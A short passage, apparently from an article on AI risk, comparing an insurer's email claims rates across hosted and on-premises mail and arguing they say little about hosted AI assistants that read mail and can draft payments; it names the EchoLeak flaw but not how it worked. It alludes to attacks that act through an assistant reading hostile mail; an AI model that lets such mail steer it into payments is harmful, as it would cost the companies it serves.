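Insurers' results on hosted email are harder to apply to AI assistants. The insurer At-Bay found a claims frequency of 0.19% among companies using Microsoft Exchange, compared with 0.14% for Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for Google's. A hosted AI assistant may bring a similar benefit, since suppliers can fix flaws centrally, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. But the email figures cover attacks on companies where people read the mail, so they don't measure the risk when a hosted assistant reads it and has permission to draft payments.
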